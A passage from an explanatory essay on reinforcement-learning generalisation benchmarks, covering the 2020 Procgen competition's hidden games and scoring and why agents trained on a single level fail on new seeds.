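The organisers of the 2020 Procgen competition therefore kept whole games secret. They created four games in addition to the sixteen public ones (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents, and the organisers ran it on games the entrants had never seen. In the generalisation track, each agent trained on 200 levels of a game for 8 million steps, and the organisers then tested it on 1,000 random levels.

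Testing on hidden games gives much stronger protection than new level seeds alone, but the protection was incomplete. The hidden games counted for half of the score in the second round but only a fifth in the final, where all twenty games had equal weight. The organisers evaluated 4,805 submissions during the competition, and almost all of the top teams tuned their settings. Any feedback on the hidden games would have let entrants tune to them without seeing them.

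The final score was the best of three trials. If a team's trial scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the team's mean, which favours inconsistent methods. The winning team scored 0.61 on the normalised scale and the organisers' baseline scored 0.20, so luck across trials is unlikely to explain the gap. The next two teams scored 0.529 and 0.519, and luck could easily have decided their order.

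### When the agent fails on new seeds

Failure on new seeds also does not show that an agent's learning algorithm cannot generalise, because the training level may not have contained what the agent needed to learn. For example, an agent trained on a single Crafter map with no diamonds cannot discover how to mine them.

Kirk and colleagues found no benchmark of purely generated levels that trains agents on a single level, probably because the task is so difficult. They consider it unreasonable to expect an ordinary agent trained on one NetHack level to cope with very different levels, which may contain monsters and objects it has never met. More practice on the same level is unlikely to help much, because it adds little variety. The agent would need some other source of knowledge, such as earlier training on related tasks, a network designed around what the levels have in common, or a chance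 to adapt during the test.

Several of the failures above disappeared when researchers changed the training data but not the algorithm. Stanić and colleagues' simple agent scored 7.3 with unfamiliar objects, but 10.0 after training in which each new appearance made up 16% of the objects. Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued the coin much more often once its position varied in a few training levels. Packer and colleagues' PPO agents usually did much worse when tested on random variations of a task after training on one version, but did fairly well if they had trained on such variations.

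When an agent trained on a single level fails on new seeds, the control agent trained on varied levels helps to find the cause. If the control succeeds on new seeds, the single training level was the problem. If it also fails, the experimenter should check whether it learned the task at all. Packer and colleagues tested EPOpt, which concentrates training on the environments where an agent does worst. Combined with one standard algorithm, EPOpt succeeded only about 2% of the time even in its training environment, so its low scores elsewhere were no evidence about generalisation.

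We can learn something about an algorithm from its failure when another algorithm succeeds after the same training, as C-BET did in Habitat. Pre-training in a single apartment clearly allowed some transfer, and the competing methods achieved less of it. But they might have done well after pre-training in a hundred apartments.
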